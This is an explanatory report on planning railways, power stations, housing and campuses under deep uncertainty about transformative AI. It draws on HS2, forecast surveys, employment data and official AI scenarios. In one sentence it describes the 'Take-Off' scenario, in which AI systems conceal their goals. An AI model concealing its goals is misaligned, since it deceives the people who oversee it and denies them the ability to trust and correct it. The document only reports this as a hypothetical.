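# Planning long-lived infrastructure under deep uncertainty about transformative AI

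## Why assets that last 50 years are hard to plan around AI

Long-lived infrastructure includes railways, power stations, homes, campuses and similar works that people use for decades. Planners justify each project by estimating who will use it, how much and for how long. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects all of these estimates because it may change what work people do, where they do it and how much electricity the economy needs. Informed people disagree widely about how far and how fast AI will change these things, and planners have to commit the money before that disagreement is settled.

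### Slow assets and a fast technology

Railways are designed to last especially long and take especially long to build. High Speed Two (HS2), the line that Britain is building between London and Birmingham, has a design life of 120 years, according to *Designing for Resilience and Sustainability*, a paper on two of its viaducts. Hong Kong's Highways Department prescribes the same 120 years for road tunnels unless the parties agree otherwise. Railways also have long lead times, the years between deciding on an asset and bringing it into use. Work on HS2 began in 2020. According to *High Speed Two reset* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, the first trains should start running between May 2036 and October 2039, and the full line into central London should open between May 2040 and December 2043. Northern Powerhouse Rail, a programme to link the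 cities of northern England, still has no detailed design after 12 years, according to Young's *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn* (2026).

Other assets are faster to build, but their timelines vary more, so these figures are only rough. A gas-fired power station takes perhaps three to five years from the decision to build until it first generates electricity, and then runs for about 30. A nuclear station can take 15 years and run for 60. A house can be built in under a year once the land has permission, which may itself take several years, and people will probably still live in it 80 years later. A university might need five years to fund, design and build a laboratory that it expects to keep for 50.

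AI develops on a much shorter timescale than infrastructure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a piece arguing that the best existing systems already count as artificial general intelligence, loosely AI with the breadth of human ability. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets the bar a little higher but grants that the question is debatable. Nine years earlier, the same essay notes, there were no large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, and Northern Powerhouse Rail has gone longer than that without a detailed design.

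### Transformative AI and deep uncertainty

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The wording comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which complained that most people who encountered the definition took it too lightly, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound ordinary. Forethought offers some markers for the threshold, such as AI making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the global rate of technological progress.

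The definition of transformative AI specifies the size of the change but not its direction. Mass unemployment would empty commuter trains, while faster technological progress with most people still in work could fill them or produce a better way to travel. Two planners can therefore both be certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 and still disagree about whether to build a new commuter line.

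That kind of disagreement is the mark of deep uncertainty. The standard definition, which Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, take from earlier work at the RAND Corporation, covers situations where the experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things:

- the right model of how the system works
- the probabilities to attach to its main variables
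- how to value the possible outcomes

Ordinary risk is much milder than deep uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight defined risk as the part of the unknown that one can calculate, as the probability of an event times the loss if it happens. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire does not know which will burn, but can estimate how many. Marchau and colleagues divide the range between certainty and total ignorance into four levels. At the second level, probabilities are enough to make a decision, such as which supermarket queue to join. At the third, one can list a few plausible futures but cannot say how likely each is, and the sensible response may be as simple as keeping an umbrella in the car. Deep uncertainty is the fourth level, where there are many plausible futures, or where people know only that they do not know.

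Uncertainty about AI is deep under two of the three parts of the definition, even for someone who trusts forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. There is no agreed model for predicting a station's passenger numbers once AI can do most office work, or agreement on how to weigh a shorter journey against, for instance, a livelier town at the end of it. The remaining part concerns probabilities, which forecasters do put on the arrival date. Forethought's essay, for example, gives a median of 2038, which falls inside the window for HS2's first trains, with an 80 per cent range running from 3 years to 100. Climate researchers have argued for years about whether to supply such numbers. Some say that the science does not support reliable probabilities for future climate states, while others reply that if experts refuse to supply numbers, everyone else will make up worse ones. The second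 group has a point, and a rough distribution over dates is better than a single date.

### How a conventional plan works

Most infrastructure plans follow what Marchau and colleagues call the "predict-then-act" approach. The planner starts with a single "most likely" forecast of population, income, travel or electricity use, compares it with the capacity of existing assets, and labels the shortfall the need. The planner then lists projects that would fill the shortfall, compares their costs and benefits, and recommends one.

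The comparison depends on discounting, because the costs come early and the benefits late. A discount rate is the annual rate at which a planner marks down future costs and benefits to set them beside present ones. At a rate *r*, a net benefit arriving in year *t* has a present value of that benefit divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. Adding up the discounted benefits and subtracting the discounted costs gives the project's net present value. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the UK government's guidance, used a rate of 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years and 3 per cent for the next 45, which gives:

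£100 million of benefit in year 50 × 0.1973 = £19.7 million today

The government has since lowered the headline discount rate to 3 per cent (University of York, 2026), which gives distant benefits somewhat more weight.

Discounting does little to reduce the importance of uncertainty about AI for assets that are slow to build. If year 50 counts for a fifth of its face value, not knowing what AI will have done by then matters little. But a railway that takes 20 years to open earns its first benefits at a factor of about 0.5 in the same table, and most of its construction costs fall earlier, at closer to full weight. What AI does in the 2030s and 2040s therefore matters for the years whose benefits have to justify the project.

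A plan based on a single forecast can produce infrastructure that people don't use. The Channel Tunnel between England and France is a standard example. According to Marchau and colleagues, most of the studies behind it ignored competition from low-cost airlines and the possibility that ferry operators would respond by cutting their prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast, which devastated the project's finances. A severe enough shortfall creates a stranded asset, one that loses its use or income before its owner has recovered the cost.

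The opposite error is failing to build what people will need. In 2019 the standard economics volume on AI dealt mainly with narrow systems that did one task well, according to *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek wrote for a collection of conference papers from September 2025. An electricity planner working from a central forecast that year had little reason to leave room for a computing boom worth 2 per cent of American GDP. This error is harder to see than the first. People can see an empty railway and identify the minister responsible, but a missing substation shows up only as a queue for connections and higher bills, and nobody holds an inquiry into a project that was never proposed. Planners who have suffered from one kind of mistake can easily make the other.

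### The case for leaving AI out

Very capable people deliberately leave AI out of such plans, for decent reasons. One is that technologies spread slowly. After the first power stations opened in the 1880s, American factories took roughly four decades to run mainly on electric motors, because owners had to rebuild their factories to get the benefit. The same may be true of AI. The economist Ben Jones, as summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new things would limit the speed of innovation. Managers are also slow to redesign work, so a sudden supply of machine talent may go underused for a while.

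People will also keep needing homes, water and power, and investors appear to believe this. The Lowy Institute's *Big tech wants to join the HALO club* describes a fashion for "heavy assets, low obsolescence", in which investors unsettled by AI have moved their money into utilities and other infrastructure because they think software cannot easily replace a grid or a pipeline.

Public bodies also revise their plans on a fixed cycle. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans flood defences, reviews its main decisions every six years. This gives planners a reason not to guess about AI in 2045, since the next edition can deal with whatever has happened by 2031. A planner who writes a dramatic date into a statutory document also risks looking foolish if nothing dramatic happens that year, and may find it harder to get people to listen next time.

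Some projects don't need special methods for deep uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues argue that these methods are worth using when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complicated and the planner has many options. A water company replacing a burst main under an occupied street faces none of these conditions, so it should go ahead without the special methods.

The arguments from slow adoption and basic needs are weaker than they look for a new railway, power station or campus. Even if AI took forty years to spread, as electrification did, it would do so within the first third of HS2's design life. The argument from basic needs shows that there will be demand, but gives little indication of where or how much. A country could need as many homes as the central forecast shows, but need a good share of them in different towns.

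The most practical of these arguments is that plans can be revised. HS2 is a fair test because governments have revised it repeatedly, though the revisions changed only what had not yet been built. In 2023 ministers cancelled everything beyond Birmingham, after HS2 Ltd, the state company in charge, had signed a contract for the trains. At their planned length, those trains are too long for the stations on the existing line farther north. The National Audit Office found that trains half as long would have fewer seats than those now in service. In May 2026 ministers also agreed to lower the top speed from 360 to 320 kilometres an hour. That saved money on signalling and testing, but HS2 Ltd will still finish the civil engineering to the original specification.

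Revising a plan also helps less as more of the money is spent. A sound appraisal ignores sunk costs, meaning spending that no later decision can recover. In 2026, the Department for Transport therefore excluded the £46.8 billion already spent on HS2. Counting what it would cost to abandon the works, it estimated the benefits of finishing the line at 1.5 to 6.4 times the remaining cost. Had officials known the current costs when work began in 2020, they would have expected 30 to 40 pence of benefit for each pound. In *HS2 reset*, her statement to Parliament that May, Transport Secretary Alexander said that cancelling the line could cost almost as much as completing it. AI played no part in HS2's rising costs, but an appraisal would treat a collapse in expected passengers the same way, and finishing could still be the best remaining choice by the time the collapse was clear.

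Planners may also learn too late how AI will develop. Forethought judges that the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear until the events are imminent or under way, when only blunt responses remain. A six-year review helps if the evidence arrives before planners sign the contracts.

Some revisions succeed, usually because someone kept the means to make them. In January 2026 the government decided to keep part of the land bought for the cancelled section of HS2 north of Birmingham. By November ministers were planning to restore the link to Manchester, as Vickers reported in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (2026), and some of the land will already be publicly owned when they start.

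### The order of the task

If a plan can change cheaply only where somebody has prepared for the change, most of the thinking about AI has to come before construction. The planner first sets out a range of futures, including some in which AI falls short of expectations. Each future is a complete set of assumptions about outside conditions. The planner then translates each one into demand for the asset, such as the number of passengers, megawatts, households or students, and tests the candidate projects against all of the futures. The best-known tool for this testing is robust decision making, a method that uses many simulated futures. Next, the planner estimates the cost of flexibility, which includes the cost of building in stages or waiting and the cost of the delay itself. Finally, before anyone signs a contract, the planner decides which measurements to watch and what readings should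 trigger a change of course.

If planners start with too narrow a range of AI forecasts, every later step will be flawed, however careful the modelling. They therefore need to know first how widely serious forecasts differ.

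## How far forecasts of AI and work disagree

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a barely measurable gain in productivity to mass unemployment within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One of the lowest is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that realistic near-term adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Arnon, using the Wharton Budget Model, projects that AI will make GDP 1.5 per cent larger by 2035 and 3.7 per cent larger by 2075. OECD economists expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries, which compounds to between 4 and 14 per cent. At the other extreme, Dario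 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years.

A planner can't just use the lowest and highest of these forecasts as a range, because they measure different things over different periods and are based on different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's figure covers tasks that AI could soon do profitably. Amodei, as quoted by Forethought, thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030.

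### The same questions for everyone

Karger and colleagues got round this by putting identical questions to four groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same work, lists the participants as 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

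Each person forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first with everything considered and then under three assumptions about what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

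For employment, the main measure was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It stood at 62.6 per cent in January 2025. The median answers for mid-century were:

| Group | GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | GDP growth after rapid AI progress | Participation, 2050 | Participation after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
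| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups are closer together than the public debate suggests. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect unemployment of 6 per cent in 2050 and the AI experts 8 per cent, both below the bottom of Amodei's range. Part of that gap arises because unemployment excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and these forecasters expect AI to push many people out of the labour force. Labour force participation is therefore the better number for a planner. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes official projections for the US Congress, projects participation of about 62 per cent in the late 2040s. A plan that uses this projection would assume participation nearly four points above the economists' central forecast.

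The medians also don't show how unsure each person was. The typical economist's 80 per cent range for participation in 2050, assuming rapid progress, ran from 45.5 to 61 per cent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual ranges, they found a roughly one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 per cent. A planner who took the four medians in the last column as the range would test a plan only against participation between 54 and 58 per cent, and would miss most of what the same people thought possible.

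### What the disagreement turns on

It is natural to assume that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, reached exactly that conclusion in 2025. They tested it by splitting up the variance of the pooled forecasts. If *Y* is an outcome such as participation and *S* is the AI scenario, then:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

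The first term is the spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The second is the spread between the average outcomes of the different scenarios. Each term then divides again, into the doubt within each forecaster's mind and the disagreement between forecasters. For the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, the shares were:

- doubt about the outcome within a scenario: 57 per cent
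- disagreement about the outcome within a scenario: 40 per cent
- doubt about which scenario will come: 3.5 per cent
- disagreement about which scenario will come: 0.2 per cent

On these figures, economists who agreed completely about AI in 2030 would still disagree about work in 2050 almost as much as they do now. This probably overstates the result a little, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both expect slow progress until then may expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. But the same pattern holds for participation in 2030, where this objection has little force. Disagreement about effects accounts for 11.6 per cent of the variance there, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.2 per cent.

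Adoption, one of those effects, can be fast but shallow. The Banque de France's *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that more than two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026. Most used general-purpose tools for work such as administration and sales, and saw limited economic effects. The firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years. The economists in the American survey expected AI to assist about 10 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 40 per cent in 2050.

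Forecasters also differ on whether people who lose one kind of work will find another. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 per cent of the labour force to 57 per cent by 2050, while office and analytical jobs stay near 20 per cent. The AI experts expect care and service jobs to reach only 50 per cent, and the public expects them to shrink to 42 per cent.

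Much of this depends on how quickly robots improve. The rapid scenario combines highly capable software with capable robots, and respondents who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in software and slower progress in robots. The economists forecast that manual and industrial jobs would fall from 13 to 8 per cent of the labour force in that scenario. If robots lag, many of those jobs will survive and more of the losses will be in office work, which is a different problem for anyone planning a business district.

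Governments could slow AI adoption with regulation, and they also influence how many people want a job. The economists estimated that a universal basic income would lower labor force participation in 2030 by about 2 percentage points. Their central forecast for that year differs from their forecast under rapid AI progress by roughly the same amount, so a change in welfare policy could matter as much to a planner as rapid AI progress.

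### What employment records show so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could do, divided them into five groups and compared workers of the same age. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The headline result follows from those two numbers:

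0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19 per cent

Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people. The falls were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew in occupations where AI mostly helps people do their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the shortfall. The shortfall shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their data, which over-represent big firms, than in national surveys. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar fall among young workers. That fall was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, which weakens the simplest explanation, that AI adoption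 caused it.

In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

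Canada gives the weakest signal. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, compared groups of occupations by their exposure to AI and by how well AI complements them. Employment generally grew in every group from November 2022 to December 2025. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get another job.

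For 2050, the American and French studies are most useful for showing who is affected first. If AI is the cause, it affects new entrants before it affects total employment, so a planner watching only the total would notice late. The Canadian study is a reason not to read too much into the other two. None of the three gives a level of employment for 2050, because records from 2026 can't show which occupations people will invent in the 2030s or which ones better AI will remove. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to make any prediction. The young Americans in their data will be in their late forties by 2050. They may recover from a late start or be worse off throughout their careers, and less than four years of records can't show which.

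### How past forecasts have done

AI forecasts now have a short track record, and those about capabilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

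Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd, as part of a forecasting panel, predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published its system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

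Other panels did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7 per cent. The clear failure was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters do tend to underestimate progress, but not consistently, and 18 months of unusually quick progress can't prove that they will keep doing so.

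Forecasts of the economy have held up better. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A planner should therefore widen the range mainly to allow for faster AI progress, without assuming that jobs will disappear at the same speed. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance in a survey that closed seven months before the mathematics result, and they might well give it a higher chance today. Rapid progress should count as one of the main futures, because a plan that treats it as a remote possibility relies on forecasts of AI progress, which have recently been the least accurate. Nobody has yet tested the forecasts of economic effects over anything close to 24 years, so there is no case for narrowing that part of the range.

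### Scenarios that stop in 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, gives British planners five official AI futures. The office scored six uncertainties from 1 to 5: AI capability, access, security and adoption, plus worker displacement and international cooperation. For the first edition, officials combined the extremes of five such scales into 32 possible worlds and removed the implausible ones. Experts then chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The 2026 edition keeps the method but scores displacement separately from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without replacing many people.

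In two of the scenarios, AI progress slows. Adoption is limited and few jobs are lost in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier cheap and widely available models displace considerably more workers. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both assume AI that can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, firms displace a large share of office workers by 2030. In the last scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, displacement is widespread, and AI systems conceal their goals.

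The middle pair is the most useful for planning infrastructure because it holds AI fixed and varies what happens to workers. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among economists is about how a given level of AI would affect workers.

A set of scenarios that ends in 2030 helps much less with an asset such as HS2, which will open well after that. Each scenario has a short outlook to 2040, but a power station opened in 2038 would be only two years old by then. The scenarios also have no probabilities attached and leave out UK government action, so a planner has to add regulation and welfare policy. They generally assume that better AI means more adoption, although the office warns that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption. Economists who expect strong AI and ordinary growth have something close to that combination in mind, and it deserves a place in any planner's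 set.

In Slow Burn, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030. That part of the scenario is already dated, because according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, four months after publication. The five scenarios work best as starting points for the 2030s, each of which can lead in more than one direction. In the outlook for Slow Burn, for example, AI's economic legacy might stay as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s, or a new kind of system might arrive after institutions have stopped expecting one.

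### Planning for early and late arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should stop trying to decide whether transformative AI will come early or late. Anyone with a narrow range of dates has to believe that they see more clearly than equally informed people who disagree, and Ord thinks people disagree too much for that to be reasonable. Many experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading voice for early dates, considers 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27 per cent chance of its arriving by then, and his 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects later dates, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote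 work.

Ord concludes that uncertainty does not allow an official to pick whichever credible date is convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it will stay quiet, even though experts think it probably will. Ord argues that society should prepare somewhat more for the early arrival of transformative AI than the probabilities suggest, because it is least ready for that case, but should also continue with projects that take years to have an effect. His example is a book that needs five years to have any influence. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first and makes the book useless, the project still retains 80 per cent of its expected value.

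That calculation does not apply neatly to a railway, because transformative AI might fill its trains rather than make it useless. The planner needs to know how the line would perform in either case, and a single percentage reduction in its benefits can't show that.

Todd's scoring suggests that some groups of informed forecasters deserve more weight than others, so it is fair to object to treating them all as equals. That objection supports moving some probability towards earlier dates, but not dropping the late ones, because forecasting test scores correctly for 18 months is poor evidence about obstacles that might appear in the 2030s.

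### Five employment futures to 2050

To test a plan against a range this wide, planners first have to reduce it to a handful of futures. The five below use American participation rates, mostly from the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey. Planners in other countries could apply the differences in the fourth column to their own projections if they assume AI would change participation by similar amounts there. The economists' central forecast of 58 per cent has no row because it falls between the first and third futures.

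The last two futures reach the same level in 2050 by different routes. An asset that opens in 2038 would have weak demand from the start in one of them, but in the other it would have a couple of normal years, which could lead its owners to expand just before demand falls. The number of people working is also a poor guide to where people live or travel, so planners have to estimate those separately.

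| Future | What happens | Participation in 2050 | Difference from the first future | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | Progress is slow to 2030 and work changes gradually | 59% | None | Karger and colleagues: economists' median after slow progress |
| Fast AI, most people still work | New jobs replace most of those lost | 61% | +2 points | Karger and colleagues: top of the typical economist's 80% range after rapid progress; the new jobs follow Augmented Growth from the Government Office for Science |
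| Fast AI, gradual exit | Care and service jobs grow, but many people leave the labour force | 55% | −4 points | Karger and colleagues: economists' median after rapid progress |
| Fast AI, mass exit | Firms replace most office workers and robots follow | 45.5% | −14 points | Karger and colleagues: bottom of the same 80% range; the cause is an assumption |
| Late break | As in the first future until 2040, then mass exit within ten years | 45.5%, down from about 60% in 2040 | −14 points | Assumption, prompted by the late dates in Forethought's range |

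## How AI could change where people live, work and travel

To size a rail line or a housing estate, a planner has to turn a national employment future into demand at a particular place. The usual method is to write demand as a few quantities multiplied together and then ask what AI would do to each. Take an invented city with a commuter railway into its centre:

daily rail commuters = central jobs × share of workers attending that day × share of those who travel by rail

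If there are 1,000,000 jobs, 60 per cent of workers attend on a given day and 50 per cent of those travel by rail, the railway carries 300,000 commuters a day. A housing planner can similarly estimate demand for homes in a town from the region's population, the average household size and the share of households that choose that town.

AI could change where people live, work and travel through at least six channels: the number and type of jobs, how often people go to their workplaces, how much firms gain from being close together, household income and leisure, self-driving vehicles, and automated construction. Each could draw people into big cities or spread them out, and the evidence is much better for some channels than for others.

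### Which places have the exposed jobs

Since 2019, expert opinion about which places AI will affect most has shifted from rural areas to cities. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* cites a 2019 study predicting that automation would hit rural areas hardest because it would replace routine tasks. But large language models turned out to be good at research, coding and analysis, which are mostly done in city offices.

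Researchers map exposure to AI by scoring occupations. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI* weighted each occupation's score by its share of local jobs. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) did the same with scores based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, counting uses that automate a task twice as heavily as uses that assist a person. Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle's King County were among the highly exposed places. Exposure was 13 to 17 per cent in states such as Massachusetts, New York and California, and 10 to 11 per cent in states such as Nevada, Mississippi and Wyoming. The gap between these states is modest, but an office district would probably score well above its state.

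Smaller cities can be exposed too. GlobeSt's *University Cities Emerge as Hidden Hotspots for AI Driven Displacement* (2026) describes a Tufts University index that ranks Durham and Raleigh in North Carolina near the top by share of jobs at risk, alongside San Jose and Washington.

AI could disperse jobs if it replaces office work, because city centres would lose the most, while the care and service jobs that many economists expect to grow are spread out roughly as the population is. It could instead concentrate jobs in cities if the jobs exposed to AI change or multiply rather than disappear. Muro and colleagues warn that their exposure scores do not imply imminent job losses, and they cite research in which AI adoption created jobs and attracted educated workers.

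Evidence from Beijing gives some support to the case for concentration. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 for exposure to generative AI and mapped them by neighbourhood. After ChatGPT appeared, exposed jobs stayed clustered in the core, with some spreading to the city's official sub-centre but hardly any to the outer suburbs. Employers in the core kept seeking highly skilled people but offered them lower wages. Neighbourhoods with exposure one standard deviation higher in 2018 had wages about 13 per cent lower after ChatGPT than they would otherwise have had. The estimate for 2024 alone is smaller and statistically weak, and job advertisements don't measure commuting. Still, planners should allow for the possibility that people keep commuting to the centre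 but are less able to pay higher fares or rents.

### Attendance and the precedent of 2020

The shift to remote work after 2020 is the nearest precedent for a technology suddenly changing where people need to be. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a monthly survey of American workers, found that they worked about 26 per cent of paid days at home in July 2026. The pandemic brought a lasting increase in working from home, equal to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace.

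Long-range planners in 2020 would have had trouble guessing how much people would later work from home. Americans with graduate degrees worked 59 per cent of their days at home that year, 36 per cent in 2023 and 32.7 per cent in the first part of 2026. A planner who treated the 2020 figure as permanent would have expected these workers to go to their workplaces on 41 per cent of days, but by 2026 they were going on about 67 per cent. A planner who expected a full return would also have been wrong.

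Most people who work remotely do so for only part of the week. Over the past year, 62 per cent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 per cent split their week between home and the workplace, and 12 per cent were fully remote. Someone who goes in twice a week can live farther from the office but still has to travel there, so a railway may carry these commuters on fewer but longer journeys.

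The pandemic shift to remote work differs from AI in several ways. Remote workers kept their jobs and pay, so their spending moved from the centre to the suburbs, whereas workers replaced by AI would have less to spend anywhere. The pandemic sent people home within weeks, while firms adopt AI at different speeds, which may give planners more warning. Remote work also didn't change vehicles or building methods, as AI might. The precedent is most useful as evidence that a place can lose much of its daytime population while national employment recovers.

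AI could raise or lower office attendance. Employers who need fewer people have more power to make staff come in, and the American office market shows hints of this. Building Design+Construction's *Office demand reaches highest post-pandemic level in the first quarter of 2026* reports that demand for offices rose 13 per cent in a year while office employment fell 0.5 per cent. Stricter attendance rules would explain that, but so would AI companies renting space ahead of hiring. The demand index is also volatile, and fell 12 per cent in the following quarter, according to VTS's *Tech Demand Broadens Across Major Office Markets* (2026).

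AI tools could let people and jobs spread out by taking over some of the coordination that now requires meetings. Barrero and colleagues find that hybrid workers use AI more than anyone else, but these workers also earn the most, so the difference may only reflect the kind of jobs they have.

Remote work also changes where AI affects employment. A bank in a city that adopts AI quickly may employ people who live in a city that adopts it slowly. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that accounting for remote work lowers the exposure of finance workers in the San Francisco Bay Area by 16.8 per cent in 2027, because many of them work for firms elsewhere. A planner who counts only local employers could therefore misjudge local housing demand.

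### Why firms cluster

Firms pay high rents in big cities because they share suppliers, find suitable staff more easily and learn from one another. High rents and congestion push them apart. *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics* (2025), a study of Japan, allows that AI could strengthen the benefits of proximity or create "virtual agglomeration", in which firms get those benefits without being neighbours.

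AI companies have so far chosen to locate near one another. *AI Office Demand Report*, a study by Moreira for the property-data company VTS, counts 16.8 million square feet of offices that AI firms were seeking in 17 American markets. San Francisco, Silicon Valley and New York accounted for 63 per cent of it. AI firms signed more than half of San Francisco's new leases in the second quarter of 2026, according to CoStar's *AI firms account for most new office leases* (2026). Meanwhile, GlobeSt's *Tech Leasing Rebounds in Gateway Cities as AI Reshapes Demand* (2026) reports that leasing fell in Washington, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Denver and Dallas.

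The office boom has spread, but mostly within the same region. In earlier cycles, companies such as Google and Apple started in Silicon Valley and expanded north into San Francisco. *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south* (Neely, 2026) describes expansion from San Francisco into Silicon Valley, where office vacancy has fallen to 14.1 per cent.

Moreira expects AI firms to spread to more cities later, because engineers are scarce, San Francisco is expensive and earlier technology booms also moved outward once their first locations filled up. Demand from AI firms in Seattle grew 390 per cent in a year, but only to 315,000 square feet, about 2 per cent of the total. Moreira also gives the counter-argument that the leading AI companies resemble research organisations, and their specialists do not move easily to other cities.

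This is good evidence about the companies that make AI but weak evidence about the far larger number that will use it. An insurer that uses AI to halve its clerical staff has no particular reason to move near OpenAI. Even in San Francisco, the boom has filled only part of the office space that remote work emptied. Vacancy there fell from 34.7 to 29.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, the largest fall in the country, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). A planner could reasonably assume strong clustering in a handful of districts, but not in every city centre.

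### Income and free time

Income from AI may concentrate people in a city even if AI creates few jobs there. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that the city's median price for a single-family house rose 29 per cent in a year. Kaufman, a property investor, also warns that the recovery depends on a few companies. Anthropic alone grew from 940 staff at the end of 2024 to roughly 5,300 by late September 2026. If one or two such employers shrank, a district sized for them would lose its tenants and many of its home buyers at the same time.

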